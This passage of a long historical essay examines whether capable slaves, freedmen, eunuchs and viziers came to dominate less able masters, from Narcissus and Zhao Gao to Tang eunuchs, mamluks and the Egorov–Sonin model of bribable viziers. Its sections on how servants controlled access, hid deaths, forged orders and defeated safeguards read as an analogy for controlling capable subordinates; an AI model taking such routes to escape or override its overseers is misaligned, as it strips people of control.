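Wiener's slave was a philosopher. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius names seven philosophers who had been slaves in *Noctes Atticae*, a second-century miscellany. Six of them had owners in the Greek world. Some writers say that Phaedo's owner forced him into prostitution until Socrates persuaded a friend to buy him and let him study. Pompylus belonged to Theophrastus, Persaeus to Zeno, and Mys to Epicurus. These owners were three of the most famous philosophers of their time, so they were probably abler thinkers than their slaves. Diogenes Laertius reports in *The Cynics and Stoics* that Menippus belonged to a citizen of Pontus, on the Black Sea. Diogenes the Cynic had an owner in Corinth.

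Epictetus was born a slave in Asia Minor in the middle of the first century AD. His owner in Rome, Epaphroditus, was a freedman who handled petitions for the emperor Nero. Bradley's *Slavery and Society at Rome* (1994) argues that Epictetus became a philosopher because of slavery, which took him to Rome and introduced him to philosophy there. He later became famous as a teacher at Nicopolis in Greece, where Roman officials stopped to hear him.

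Epictetus told his pupils about a slave who came to dominate Epaphroditus, a cobbler called Felicio. Epaphroditus had sold him as useless, but someone in the emperor's household bought him and he became the emperor's cobbler. Felicio was no cleverer than before, but he now had influence with the emperor, so Epaphroditus began to flatter him and consult him on important business.

The ancient story closest to Wiener's is about Diogenes the Cynic, a Greek of the fourth century BC. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, translated in 1925, tells how pirates captured Diogenes and put him up for sale in Crete. When the auctioneer asked what he was good at, he answered, "In ruling men." He pointed to a well-dressed Corinthian called Xeniades and said, "Sell me to this man; he needs a master." Xeniades bought him, put him in charge of his children and household, and went about saying that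 a good spirit had entered his house. *Wisdom from the Early Cynics, Diogenes 17* (2023), on the blog The Death of Marcus Aurelius, reprints another exchange. Diogenes told his new owner to obey orders. When Xeniades replied with a line of verse about rivers flowing backwards, Diogenes asked whether he would have said that to a doctor he had bought.

Diogenes openly claims authority because he knows more, and Xeniades gives it to him and is delighted with the result. Diogenes directs his master without going against his wishes. The story may not be true. World History Encyclopedia's *The Life of Diogenes of Sinope in Diogenes Laertius* leaves open whether it is a fable, and the ancient versions disagree. In Gellius's, Xeniades frees Diogenes before entrusting the children to him. Philosophers had a reason to like the story in any version, because it let them believe that a wise man is free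 even while being sold as a slave.

### Greeks who hired themselves out

Many of the philosophers in great Roman houses were free men on a salary. The Greek satirist Lucian, in *De mercede* ("On Salaried Posts in Great Houses", translated in 1921), calls this voluntary slavery and tries to talk a friend out of it. The candidate spends weeks on rich men's doorsteps, tips the doorman for remembering his name, and sits an examination while rivals disparage him. If he gets the post, he finds that his employer, who has no interest in Homer or Plato, wants a man with a long beard and a Greek mantle walking in his escort so that people will think the employer has taste.

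According to Lucian, the scholar gets half a tiny chick and the worst wine at dinner. A rich woman listens to his lecture on chastity while her maids do her hair, and keeps him waiting while she answers a note from her lover. One Stoic, Thesmopolis, had to carry his employer's pregnant lapdog on a journey, and she reportedly had her puppies in his cloak. When the scholar is old and ill, the household gets rid of him on a false charge.

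Lucian admits that he never held such a post, and he makes each humiliation as funny as he can. But his account shows why a philosopher far more capable than his employer may still have no influence. The rich man needs only the philosopher's appearance, whereas Aghion and Tirole's owner needed her manager's knowledge.

### The whip and the promise of freedom

An owner who felt that a slave was getting the better of him could respond brutally. In *The Bitter Chain of Slavery*, Bradley describes how owners could sell household slaves on a whim, flog them, or hand them over to torturers on the staff. No long account by a Roman slave survives, so Bradley relies on fiction, letters and poems by people who took slavery for granted, and looks for what the writers treat as normal.

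Bradley does not conclude that masters always won. In a story he takes from Plutarch, the consul Piso tells his slaves to answer his questions and add nothing. Piso gives a dinner for a magistrate called Clodius and waits for him all evening before learning that Clodius had declined. A slave knew this but had not told Piso because he had not asked. In a poem by Martial, a barber with his razor at his master's throat demands his freedom and a fortune. The master agrees, but once the razor is out of the way he can have the barber's hands and legs broken. Bradley doubts that either scene happened as told, but thinks they show what owners feared.

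The state also supported owners' control over their slaves. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city. By custom, all the slaves in the house, about four hundred, had to die with the murderer. Tacitus reports in *The Annals* (trans. A. S. Kline, 2017) that the senator Gaius Cassius argued for killing them all as an example, and that the authorities executed them despite popular opposition. This custom gave every slave a strong reason to watch the others.

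Owners still needed slaves who could think for themselves. *The mind of the slave* (Giannella, 2014) finds that Roman writers and lawyers wanted highly talented slaves but feared that those slaves would betray them. An owner could sue anyone who corrupted his slave, but he could never be sure what the slave was thinking. If a slave managed a business for him, the owner even had a legal advantage in not knowing about its day-to-day dealings.

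The hope of freedom probably did more than physical punishment to keep an educated slave's interests close to his master's. Many able slaves in Rome did become free, as Wiener expected, but they did so because their owners freed them, often as a reward for good service, rather than by insisting on their own way.

### Narcissus and the fall of Messalina

Claudius, emperor from AD 41 to 54, ran much of his government through his freedmen. Narcissus was his secretary, Pallas was his treasurer, and Callistus dealt with petitions. They are the best-documented match for Wiener's picture, although they were no longer slaves and nobody describes them as philosophers. Tacitus tells the fullest story about them, the fall of the empress Messalina in AD 48, in *Annals, Book XI* (Lumen Learning).

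While Claudius was away at Ostia, his wife Messalina publicly married Gaius Silius, who was about to become consul. The freedmen expected Silius to try to seize the throne and feared for their lives if he succeeded. But Claudius was devoted to Messalina and might forgive her if he let her speak. Pallas and Callistus backed out of accusing her, and Narcissus went ahead alone.

Narcissus first won over two of Claudius's concubines with gifts and promises. One told the emperor about the wedding and then asked the other, who was standing by for the purpose, whether she had heard the same. Aesop's overseer Zenas had deceived his master without any supporting witness, whereas Narcissus supplied both of the witnesses Claudius heard. The women then sent for Narcissus, who said that Silius would hold Rome unless Claudius acted quickly. Two senior officials confirmed that the wedding had taken place,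 so the accusation was true.

Claudius was so frightened that he kept asking whether he was still emperor. Narcissus said that the commander of the guard was unreliable and took command of the troops himself for one day. He insisted on a seat in the emperor's carriage so that the other passengers could not change Claudius's mind. When Messalina came into view, begging for a hearing, Narcissus shouted her down and gave Claudius a list of her affairs to look at instead. He had her children taken away before their father could see them. Tacitus wrote that "all things moved at the will of the freedman". Narcissus then led Claudius through Silius's house, which was full of imperial heirlooms, and on to the camp, where the soldiers called for punishment.

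Until that evening Claudius was still giving the orders, though Narcissus had chosen nearly everything he saw and heard. After dinner and some wine, Claudius sent word that Messalina, whom he called "the poor woman", should come the next day to plead her case. Narcissus left the room and told the officers on duty to kill her, saying that the emperor had ordered it. He thereby usurped a decision that Claudius had just kept for himself. When Claudius heard at the table that Messalina was dead, he did not ask how she had died. He called for a cup and went on with his dinner. Narcissus received the honours of a quaestor, a junior magistrate.

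We can't easily tell whether Claudius would have endorsed the killing if he had known everything. Silius may have been a real threat to him, but Narcissus was also saving himself, since a delay could, in Tacitus's view, have ruined him. Suetonius, in *The Life of Claudius, 26–33*, writes only that Claudius put his wife to death, without mentioning Narcissus. He also says that Claudius himself had signed the dowry contract for the wedding, because someone had persuaded him that it was a sham to avert a danger foretold by omens. If that is true, someone was influencing Claudius before Narcissus began to.

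### Pallas, and whether Claudius was ruled

The three freedmen then each backed a different woman to be the emperor's next wife. According to Tacitus, in Lumen Learning's *Annals, Book XII*, Claudius kept siding with whichever of them he had heard last. Eventually he called them together and made each give his reasons, much as Weber's rulers had experts argue in front of them. Pallas, who backed Agrippina, won out over the other two, including Narcissus, who had just brought down an empress. Agrippina had also been charming Claudius in person.

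Pallas received even greater honours than Narcissus. In AD 52 Claudius proposed penalties for women who married slaves, and announced that the idea had come from Pallas, a former slave. A consul designate proposed giving Pallas 15 million sesterces and the honours of a praetor, a senior magistrate. Another senator wanted to thank him because, although descended from kings, he let people regard him as one of the emperor's servants. Claudius replied that Pallas would accept the honour but stay in his honest poverty. Tacitus notes that the senate's decree praising Pallas's old-fashioned frugality was displayed in bronze, although Pallas owned 300 million sesterces, more than four hundred times the higher price for Daphnis.

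Both men lost their power soon after Claudius died. Agrippina's son Nero became emperor in 54, and Lumen Learning's text of Tacitus records that harsh imprisonment drove Narcissus to suicide, against Nero's wishes. Nero dismissed Pallas the next year. In the passage Sacred Texts reproduces, Nero joked, as Pallas left with his crowd of attendants, that Pallas was going to swear himself out of office. Tacitus later reports a belief that Nero had Pallas poisoned in 62 because Pallas had lived too long and still held his fortune.

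Suetonius wrote that Claudius "played the part, not of a prince, but of a servant" to his freedmen and wives. He tells of a centurion who reported that he had killed a former consul as ordered. Claudius said he had given no such order, but he approved the killing once his freedmen praised the soldiers for acting without one. About half a century later, Pliny the Younger came across the tomb of Pallas, one of Claudius's freedmen, and was furious to find the senate's honours recorded on it.

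These three writers had reasons to resent powerful freedmen. Tacitus and Pliny were senators, and Ancient Roman History's *household administration* notes that senators expected to be the emperor's main advisers, while Claudius did nothing to hide the influence of his freedmen and wives. Suetonius was not a senator, but he later held Narcissus's old post of imperial secretary. Tacitus also uses one phrase rather freely, writing that everything "obeyed" the freedman on the day Messalina fell and, with the same Latin verb, that everything obeyed a woman once Claudius had married Agrippina. The honours are harder to dismiss than the phrases, because Pliny read about them on Pallas's own monument.

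Other evidence suggests that Claudius often made up his own mind. In *The Life of Claudius, 18–25*, Suetonius describes him spending two nights directing the fight against a fire and paying volunteers on the spot. Suetonius also says, in chapter 25, that Claudius returned ungrateful freedmen to slavery. A bronze tablet from Lyon preserves part of a speech he gave to the senate in the year Messalina died, and its rambling history lessons sound like his own work rather than a secretary's. Claudius also gave the freedmen some of their power deliberately. Tacitus complains that he repeatedly asked for the rulings of his financial agents to carry the same weight as his own.

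Modern historians have made the freedmen look less like conspirators against the emperor. P. R. C. Weaver, in *Familia Caesaris* (1972), used thousands of inscriptions to reconstruct the careers of the emperors' slaves and freedmen, most of whom did routine administrative work and rose by regular steps. Henrik Mouritsen, in *The Freedman in the Roman World* (2011), connects much of the outrage at powerful freedmen to the shock of seeing former slaves placed above free-born citizens. Narcissus may still have been powerful, but this work makes it risky to infer how powerful he was from a senator's anger.

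There is also little sign that Narcissus was the cleverer man. Claudius was a scholar who had written long histories of the Etruscans and Carthage. Narcissus directed the draining of the Fucine Lake, where the builders dug the tunnel too shallow. The second attempt to let the water out nearly swept away a banquet. On the day Messalina fell, Narcissus had the advantage because he had prepared, kept his nerve and stayed next to the emperor.

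### The clever slave on the stage

Roman audiences had been laughing at masters like this for over two centuries. In the comedies of Plautus, who died in about 184 BC, the cleverest character is often a slave. In *Pseudolus*, the slave Pseudolus warns his master Simo that he will trick him. Simo bets him twenty minae, a large sum, that he cannot get a girl away from a pimp for Simo's lovesick son. Pseudolus does it and collects the money, but he is still a slave at the end of the play. In *Mostellaria*, Tranio convinces his master that the family house is haunted, to keep him from finding his son's drinking party inside. When the master learns the truth, Tranio takes refuge on an altar. A friend of the son begs the master to forgive Tranio, and Tranio advises the master to let him off, since he is sure to do something else tomorrow and can be punished for both. A few of these slaves do better.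 Epidicus, in the play named after him, wins his freedom.

Pseudolus and Tranio use their wits to help the son against the father, who controls the money. They disobey one master to serve another, not to take over the household.

Scholars disagree about what slave owners got out of watching these plays. Erich Segal, in *Roman Laughter* (1968), compares the plays to the Saturnalia, a festival at which slaves briefly played at being masters, and argues that the audience could enjoy the disorder because it would soon end. Kathleen McCarthy, in *Slaves, Masters, and the Art of Authority in Plautine Comedy* (2000), argues that owners could identify with the clever slave because most of them had superiors of their own to please, and that the plays gave them a rest from the strain of keeping up authority over other people. Amy Richlin, in *Slave Theater in the Roman Republic* (2017), stresses that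 many of the actors and some of the audience were slaves, who would have heard their own wishes and grievances on the stage.

Real freedmen were mocked for having been slaves. When the army refused to sail for Britain in AD 43, the freedman Narcissus got up to address the soldiers. Ancient Roman History, citing the historian Cassius Dio, relates that they shouted "Io Saturnalia", the cry of the slaves' holiday, and went aboard.

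### How often it happened

Wiener's "How often" is a claim about frequency, and no ancient writer gives a basis for estimating it. The surviving cases are also a poor sample. Tacitus wrote about Narcissus because the story was a scandal, while a slave who quietly settled his owner's affairs for thirty years would probably have left no trace, especially if the owner believed he was making the decisions himself. The shortage of examples therefore does not prove Wiener wrong.

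Gellius, Suetonius and Tacitus name no Greek philosopher who controlled a less intelligent Roman owner against the owner's wishes. They support the weaker claim that a few freedmen directed very powerful men for a time, mostly through access to them. An emperor was much easier to keep away from his own affairs than a Roman with a farm and a dozen slaves, so these cases may tell us little about ordinary households.

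## Slave soldiers, eunuchs and chief ministers

Like Claudius, who put former slaves in charge of his government, caliphs, sultans and Chinese emperors gave armies and high offices to slaves and eunuchs, often when free men were available. The sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) explains why in "The Ultimate Slave", a chapter of *Slavery and Social Death*. Rulers expected a slave to be loyal because he had no family to enrich, no rank to defend and no followers except those his master gave him. He had lost his parents and usually his homeland, and he could rarely pass on his position to his children.

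The eighth-century caliph al-Mahdi gave a practical reason for favouring his freedmen when a relative complained about it. He said he could seat a freedman beside him in public, so close that their knees touched, then send him to groom his horse without offending him. Anyone else, he said, would remind him that their own father had been a loyal supporter.

The same lack of ties made these men disposable. If a ruler killed a nobleman, the man's relatives might rebel, but a slave had no relatives at court. Patterson calls the power of such servants "utterly precarious", because it depended entirely on one person, who might die or change his mind.

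However, a ruler can get rid of a servant only as long as he has someone else to do it. Patterson quotes the historian Daniel Pipes, who noticed that the more a ruler trusts his slave soldiers, the more power they acquire and the less loyal they become. If Patterson and Pipes are right, a powerful slave should be easy to remove until his master has no other support, and very hard after that, however clever either of them is.

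### Zhao Gao and the deer

Zhao Gao was in charge of the imperial seals when China's First Emperor died on a journey in 210 BC. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, Zhao Gao and the chancellor Li Si hid the death and forged orders from the emperor. In his name, they ordered his eldest son to kill himself and gave the throne to a younger son, whom Zhao Gao had taught law. Zhao Gao then persuaded the new emperor to stay out of sight in the palace, brought about Li Si's execution and replaced him as chancellor.

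In 207 BC, with rebels advancing on the capital, Zhao Gao tested which courtiers would contradict him by bringing a deer to court and calling it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the courtiers what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and Zhao Gao later punished those who had said it was a deer. Sima Qian also gives a version in which everyone says it is a horse and the emperor, afraid that he is losing his mind, sends for a diviner. Soon afterwards Zhao Gao's men forced the emperor to kill himself. Zhao Gao gave the throne to Ziying, another member of the family, who promptly had Zhao Gao killed.

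Zhao Gao seems much cleverer than the emperor, but the emperor was young and met only the people Zhao Gao let in. The story may also be unfair to both. Sima Qian worked for the dynasty that had replaced theirs, and in an ancient bamboo manuscript published by Peking University, the First Emperor chooses the younger son himself. Later tradition describes Zhao Gao as a eunuch, though some modern historians doubt it.

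### The emperor's chamberlains

By the fourth century AD, Roman emperors lived behind elaborate court ritual, and eunuchs ran their private rooms. Hopkins (1963), in *Eunuchs in Politics in the Later Roman Empire*, noted how often ancient writers say that the chief eunuch, the grand chamberlain, held the real power in the East. He had constant access to the emperor and could influence who else saw him. In the Born Eunuchs Library's version of a joke by Ammianus Marcellinus, a historian of the time, the emperor Constantius II alone had some influence with his chamberlain, Eusebius. Constantius died in 361, and the next emperor, Julian, soon had Eusebius executed. Eutropius, chamberlain to the young emperor Arcadius, became consul in 399. He fell from power that year after a general demanded his removal and the empress turned against him, and he died within months.

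Hopkins thought the eunuchs' power came from the emperor's isolation. Hardly anyone could approach the emperor, so he needed people to carry messages and bring him news, and aristocrats despised eunuchs too much to accept them as allies. Patterson reports that Hopkins also saw that strong emperors relied on their chamberlains as much as weak ones did, which makes it unlikely that the chamberlains gained power by outwitting foolish emperors.

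Patterson replies that kings elsewhere managed with go-betweens who were not eunuchs. At the Tudor court in England, the Groom of the Stool attended the king on the lavatory. He was a man of high standing, neither a slave nor a eunuch, and he too became powerful by controlling access to the king. Patterson's own explanation is partly that eunuchs could not found families of officials, and partly that their supposed uncleanness suited them to cross the line between a sacred emperor and ordinary people. It is hard to think of evidence that would settle the second point.

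### How many Tang emperors the eunuchs enthroned

The eunuchs of China's Tang dynasty (618–907) also commanded soldiers. World History Encyclopedia's *Eunuchs in Ancient China* explains that the court created a new palace army after provincial generals rebelled in the mid-eighth century and put eunuchs in charge of it. Their control became secure after another revolt in the 780s. The army grew to about 150,000 men.

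Patterson writes that seven of the last nine Tang emperors owed their thrones to eunuchs, and that eunuchs murdered the other two. The first claim is correct. *唐代的皇位繼承和影響*, a Chinese study of the Tang succession, cites the historian Li Shutong's view that eunuchs controlled the succession in the period of the six emperors from Wenzong (enthroned in 827) to Zhaozong (enthroned in 888). 5000yan's *Sweet Dew Incident* adds the seventh, Muzong, whom eunuchs installed in 820 after killing his father. He is the weakest case, because he was already the official heir.

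The second half is wrong about the last emperor, Ai. A warlord, Zhu Quanzhong, put him on the throne and later had him killed. Eunuchs did murder Jingzong, who had succeeded his father in 824. The count could also start one reign earlier, since eunuchs helped Xianzong to the throne in 805 by pressing his father to abdicate.

The Chinese study describes how two eunuch commanders replaced Emperor Wenzong's chosen heir in 840. They said the boy was too young and sickly, but a chancellor objected that the matter was settled. The commanders forged an edict, marched soldiers to the compound where the princes lived, and fetched a different prince.

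Some of the eunuchs' choices suggest that they wanted a ruler less capable than themselves. In 846 they picked an uncle of the dead emperor who, according to the traditional histories, was thought simple-minded, though he turned out to be a capable ruler. In 873 they picked a boy of about eleven. Qiu Shiliang, one of the two commanders of 840, is supposed to have advised his fellow eunuchs when he retired to keep the emperor constantly entertained, so that he would have no time for books or scholars. If this is true, the emperors were less capable partly because the eunuchs already had power over them, and the difference in capability cannot fully explain how the eunuchs got that power.

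Wenzong had tried to get rid of the eunuchs. In December 835 his allies announced that sweet dew, a lucky sign, had fallen on a tree near the palace, and hid soldiers there to kill the eunuchs who came to look. When the wind lifted a curtain, the eunuchs saw the soldiers and ran back. They put the emperor in his litter, carried him into the inner palace, and sent out their troops, who killed the plotters and many other officials. Wenzong later said he was worse off than earlier emperors controlled by powerful lords, because his own household slaves controlled him.

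The eunuchs lost their power in 903, when Zhu Quanzhong, who had a stronger army, took control of the emperor and slaughtered them. He ended the dynasty four years later. The historian Michael Hoeckelmann argues that the great eunuch families had helped keep the late Tang regime stable, so the dynasty may have benefited from servants who dominated its emperors.

### Soldiers and stewards who took the throne

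In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built a regiment of mamluks, slave soldiers, most of them bought as boys on the steppes north of the Black Sea. He died in November 1249, while French crusaders under Louis IX were invading. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a few officers hid his death until his son Turanshah could reach Egypt. The mamluks did much to defeat the crusaders. Turanshah then gave the best posts to his own men and threatened his father's soldiers, and in May 1250 they killed him. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler and soon replaced her with a mamluk officer. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

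These men had been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought, trained and freed them, but they owed nothing to his son Turanshah. They need not have been cleverer than Turanshah. They had an army that had just won a war, and he was trying to take away their positions while depending on them for his defence.

The mayors of the palace in the Frankish kingdom, in what is now France and western Germany, were almost the opposite of Patterson's slaves. They were noblemen with estates, armed followers and sons. The mayor began as head of the king's household, and by the late seventh century he also ran the government and led the army. Charles Martel ruled without a king from 737 until his death in 741. According to the Frankish annals, his son Pippin asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope answered that it was better to give the title of king to the man who had the power.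 Pippin took the crown in 751 and sent the last king of the old dynasty, Childeric III, to a monastery.

Einhard, who wrote a biography of Pippin's son Charlemagne, describes the last kings as long-haired figures who travelled by ox-cart and gave ambassadors the answers they had been taught. His patrons' family had taken the throne from these kings, so he had reason to make them look useless. An earlier mayor, Grimoald, had tried to put his own son on the throne in the 650s and was killed for it. Charles Martel was a formidable general, but by 751 the family had also spent decades collecting land and allies.

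### Two slaves of Suleiman

The Ottoman sultans chose many of their grand viziers, or chief ministers, from slaves trained in the palace. Many came through the devshirme, a levy of boys from Christian families. The system is a useful test of Wiener's idea because palace teachers selected promising boys and educated them for years.

Ibrahim Pasha, captured as a child, was a close friend of Suleiman the Magnificent and his grand vizier from 1523. In 1533 he told Habsburg envoys that people obeyed his orders even when the sultan had ordered the opposite. He may have been boasting, but he did have enormous power over other people. A story that Patterson repeats shows how little of that power was his own. Ibrahim offered to testify in a court case, and the judge refused because he was still a slave. When Ibrahim went to the sultan in tears, Suleiman said that the judge was right in law, and could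 comfort him only by freeing him. In March 1536 Suleiman had Ibrahim strangled in the palace. No army tried to avenge him, and the treasury took his fortune.

Sokollu Mehmed, taken from a Bosnian village in the devshirme, was grand vizier under three sultans from 1565 to 1579. When Suleiman died during a siege in Hungary in September 1566, Sokollu hid the death from the army for weeks and kept issuing orders in Suleiman's name. He had the same opportunity as Zhao Gao, but he used the time to bring Suleiman's son Selim safely to the throne. Selim left most of the government to him. The next sultan, Murad III, weakened him by removing his allies, and in 1579 a man posing as a petitioner stabbed him to death.

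Sokollu was probably a better administrator than Selim, and he directed the sultan for years without turning against him. Loyalty may have been part of the reason, and he had also married Selim's daughter. But he would have gained little by rebelling, because hardly anyone would have accepted a sultan from outside the ruling family.

### Cleverness or control

The Ottoman sultans had more to fear from the janissaries, their slave infantry, than from their viziers, which suggests that superior intelligence was not the main cause of takeovers. In 1622 the janissaries deposed Osman II, who was planning to replace them, and he was murdered. Suleiman could have his grand vizier Ibrahim killed in one night because Ibrahim had no soldiers who would fight for him against the sultan.

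In China, too, eunuchs probably did not suddenly become cleverer in the 780s, when they gained secure command of the palace army. They had already influenced emperors and decided at least one succession, but only then could they enthrone one emperor after another. Their intelligence did not help them in 903. Patterson writes that "isolation is vulnerability; the control of communication is power", which fits Zhao Gao and the Roman chamberlains well. But Eusebius and Eutropius, who had access to emperors but no army of their own, both fell as soon as they lost an emperor's protection.

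Succession was especially dangerous for rulers, because servants could hide a death or forge a will, and a new ruler often had no followers yet. Turanshah, for example, had been in Egypt for only a few months. Succession was also dangerous for servants, since a new ruler might kill the old one's favourites, as Julian did.

Ability probably mattered more in deciding which subordinate won power. Charles Martel had to defeat rival claimants to his office, and Zhao Gao outmanoeuvred Li Si, an experienced chancellor. Getting command of an army may also take some cleverness. But none of these cases shows a subordinate taking over by intelligence alone, without soldiers or control of access to the ruler.

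### Safeguards and how they failed

Castration mostly stopped servants from founding dynasties, as rulers intended. No Tang eunuch made himself emperor, though there were exceptions elsewhere, such as Kafur, a eunuch who became master of Egypt and Syria in the tenth century. But eunuchs still killed emperors, and some had heirs. Hoeckelmann describes Tang eunuchs who married, adopted sons and passed on their influence. A eunuch who killed a king but could not take the throne also had to install someone else, and the new king knew what had happened to the last one. According to an article from Southern Cross University, the Persian eunuch Bagoas poisoned one king, installed Darius III and then planned to replace him too, but Darius made Bagoas drink the poison himself.

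Uprooting soldiers from their families also unintentionally made Mamluks who grew up in the same barracks loyal to one another, which helped them act together against Turanshah.

The Tang court relied on uprooting, hostages and rotation to control its frontier generals. In the 740s the chief minister Li Linfu recommended non-Chinese generals of humble birth, partly because they had no faction behind them. This is close to Patterson's explanation for the use of slaves. But the court had largely stopped rotating generals, so An Lushan held his command for over a decade and eventually had three frontier armies. His eldest son lived in the capital, where the emperor could kill him. An Lushan rebelled anyway in 755, and the emperor had the son executed. A hostage does not protect a ruler from someone who is willing to lose the hostage, or who expects to win quickly. An Lushan's revolt was the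 greatest of those that led the court to build up the palace army, which later controlled the emperors.

The emperors had meanwhile made themselves safer from their own relatives by housing the princes together under eunuch guard and barring them from commanding troops. According to the Chinese study of the succession, the princes therefore could not resist the eunuchs later and became their puppets.

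Rulers also set servants against each other. Command of the palace army was split between two eunuchs, but in 840 they worked together. Wenzong had more success at first when he promoted Qiu Shiliang to weaken an older eunuch, Wang Shoucheng, and then had Wang poisoned in 835. But the promotion also strengthened Qiu, who crushed the sweet-dew plot within weeks of Wang's death and took Wang's place as Wenzong's master.

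Another possible safeguard was to keep servants ignorant. The founder of the Ming dynasty, who ruled from 1368 to 1398, supposedly forbade eunuchs to learn to read, and later writers blamed his successors for the eunuchs' rise because they dropped the rule. Liang Shaojie (2007), in *明代宦官教育補考*, finds no direct, reliable evidence that the ban existed. One eunuch office of the time had to keep records of the emperor's decisions, so its staff must have been able to read and write.

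### The servants nobody wrote about

Like Tacitus, chroniclers elsewhere recorded scandals more readily than quiet service, and many disliked the people they described. Chinese historians were mostly scholar-officials, who competed with eunuchs for the emperor's attention. *Eunuchs in the East, Men in the West* discusses the poet Claudian, who wrote two long attacks on Eutropius while working for a rival court in the West.

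It is also hard to judge ability after the fact. When a servant dominated a ruler, writers tend to infer that the ruler was stupid and the servant clever, and the cleverness then seems to explain the domination. If Suleiman had died in 1535 with Ibrahim still in office, historians might have described Suleiman as another ruler controlled by his favourite. The prince whom the eunuchs chose in 846 looked like a fool until he had power.

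The Tang figure of seven in nine avoids one of these problems because it covers every emperor in the period. But people study that period because its eunuchs were so strong, so the figure can't represent other courts, or even the earlier Tang. It also counts emperors the eunuchs enthroned, and the eunuchs did not keep control of all of them. World History Encyclopedia's *Emperor Wuzong of Tang* notes that the eunuchs fully supported Wuzong, who came to the throne in 840, yet he avoided the eunuch dominance of earlier reigns.

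Patterson thinks that most masters were secure in their power, but that a "significant minority" of master-slave relationships were near the other extreme, often those between an absolute ruler and his chief personal slave. This is an informed judgement from wide reading, but he did not calculate a rate. That would require a list of all the chamberlains, commanders and viziers who served such rulers, including the obedient ones, and for many of them at most a name survives.

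## Why rulers choose less able servants

Court histories also leave out the people whom rulers never appointed because they seemed too clever. If rulers avoid such people, the record will contain few brilliant servants who took over, even if many would have done so given the chance.

The loyalty–competence trade-off is the choice a ruler faces when the more capable servant is also the more dangerous one. Patterson's rulers tried to avoid it by appointing men without families or allies. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that many rulers settle for mediocre people instead. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach wrote in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that they were the first to model the trade-off in autocracies.

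### How much it costs to bribe a vizier

Suppose a queen has an enemy who is strong with probability q and weak otherwise. She can survive a strong enemy only by taking expensive precautions, which would be wasted on a weak one. She can't tell which she faces, so she pays a vizier a wage, w, to find out. The enemy offers the vizier a bribe, payable on victory, to tell her that the enemy is weak.

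In a simple version of the model, the vizier always recognises a strong enemy but may mistake a weak one for strong. His competence, θ, is the probability that he recognises a weak enemy as weak. At θ = 0 he judges every enemy strong, so his opinion is uninformative, while at θ = 1 he is always right.

He has a reason to lie only when he sees signs of a strong enemy, because a weak one will never be able to pay him. If he reports the signs, the queen takes precautions, survives and pays him w. If he hides them and the enemy really is strong, she falls and he collects the bribe. If he hides them and the enemy turns out to be weak, she survives, discovers the lie and pays him nothing. The signs are correct with probability q and false with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q), so the smallest bribe that will turn him is

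w + (1 − θ)((1 − q)/q)w.

The bribe needed to turn the vizier is his wage divided by the probability that he has read the signs correctly. With q = 0.5 and w = 1, the bribe is 2 for a vizier who knows nothing, because he has only an even chance of collecting it. It falls to 1.5 at θ = 0.5 and to 1 for a perfect judge. The knowledge the queen hired the perfect judge for also makes him cheap to bribe, because he can tell when betrayal is safe.

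This version doesn't require a clever vizier to be greedier or more resentful than a dull one. Egorov and Sonin (2026) revise the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* and assume that a vizier's sympathy for the opposition is unrelated to his ability. In the revised model, viziers can also overlook a strong enemy, so a useless vizier has θ = 0.5. With the same q and w, the price still falls from 2 for the useless vizier to 1 for the perfect one. A dull vizier would be just as willing to betray the queen if he could tell when to do it. The model therefore supports Wiener's third premise, that intelligence reduces subservience, without assuming that a clever servant has a stronger will of his own.

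Threats don't solve the queen's problem, because she can punish a traitor only if she survives. Suppose a caught traitor suffers a punishment nine times as bad as his wage is good. The vizier who knows nothing now costs 11 to bribe instead of 2, and the one at θ = 0.5 costs 6. The perfect judge still costs 1, because he lies only when he is certain that she will fall and so never expects to be punished. Higher pay works better, since doubling the wage doubles the price of every vizier.

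### Which vizier the queen should hire

Suppose the enemy's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5. With the same q and w, and no punishment beyond the lost wage, the three viziers serve her as follows.

| Vizier's competence (θ) | Smallest bribe that turns him | Chance that the queen falls | Chance that she takes precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% | 45% |
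| 1 | 1 | 30% | 20% |

A vizier with perfect judgment spares the ruler most of the precautions but triples her risk of losing the throne. If precautions harm her half as much as losing the throne would, and we ignore the vizier's wage, she should hire him. If losing the throne becomes a quarter worse, perhaps because the winner would execute her, her best choice is a vizier with θ = 0.75. If precautions harm her less than about 36% as much as losing the throne would, she should hire nobody and take precautions all the time.

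Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that rulers choose abler viziers when precautions are costly, and that rulers with more to lose choose less able ones. In the 2011 paper, rulers also choose less able viziers when the enemy is richer or more likely to be strong. So the rulers who most need to know whether they are in danger tend to appoint viziers who are worse at judging it.

The 2026 paper adds that this can get worse over time. A ruler who has executed her opponents can expect the next winner to execute her. Losing power is then more dangerous for her, so she appoints less able advisers. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain why dictators who employ plenty of experts make disastrous decisions, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait or Vladimir Putin's of Ukraine in 2022. They describe advisers a ruler relies on for information as having real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense,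 so choosing less able advisers is also a way to avoid sharing power.

The model doesn't directly explain these wars. In the table, the dull vizier makes the queen safer, but she takes needless precautions. Egorov and Sonin attribute the blunders to the advice that the same poor advisers give on matters where nobody would gain by treason. That is plausible, but they chose their examples because the decisions turned out badly. They don't compare them with the decisions of dictators who had better advisers, and they acknowledge that the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the cost of invading Iraq in 2003.

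### Schooling in Stalin's secret police

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original model a "toy model", of a kind often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. But he thought it explained Russian appointments well, including that of an official who had plagiarised his dissertation and went on to oversee the education system. His historical example was Hitler, who late in the war replaced professional commanders with old comrades from the Nazi Party.

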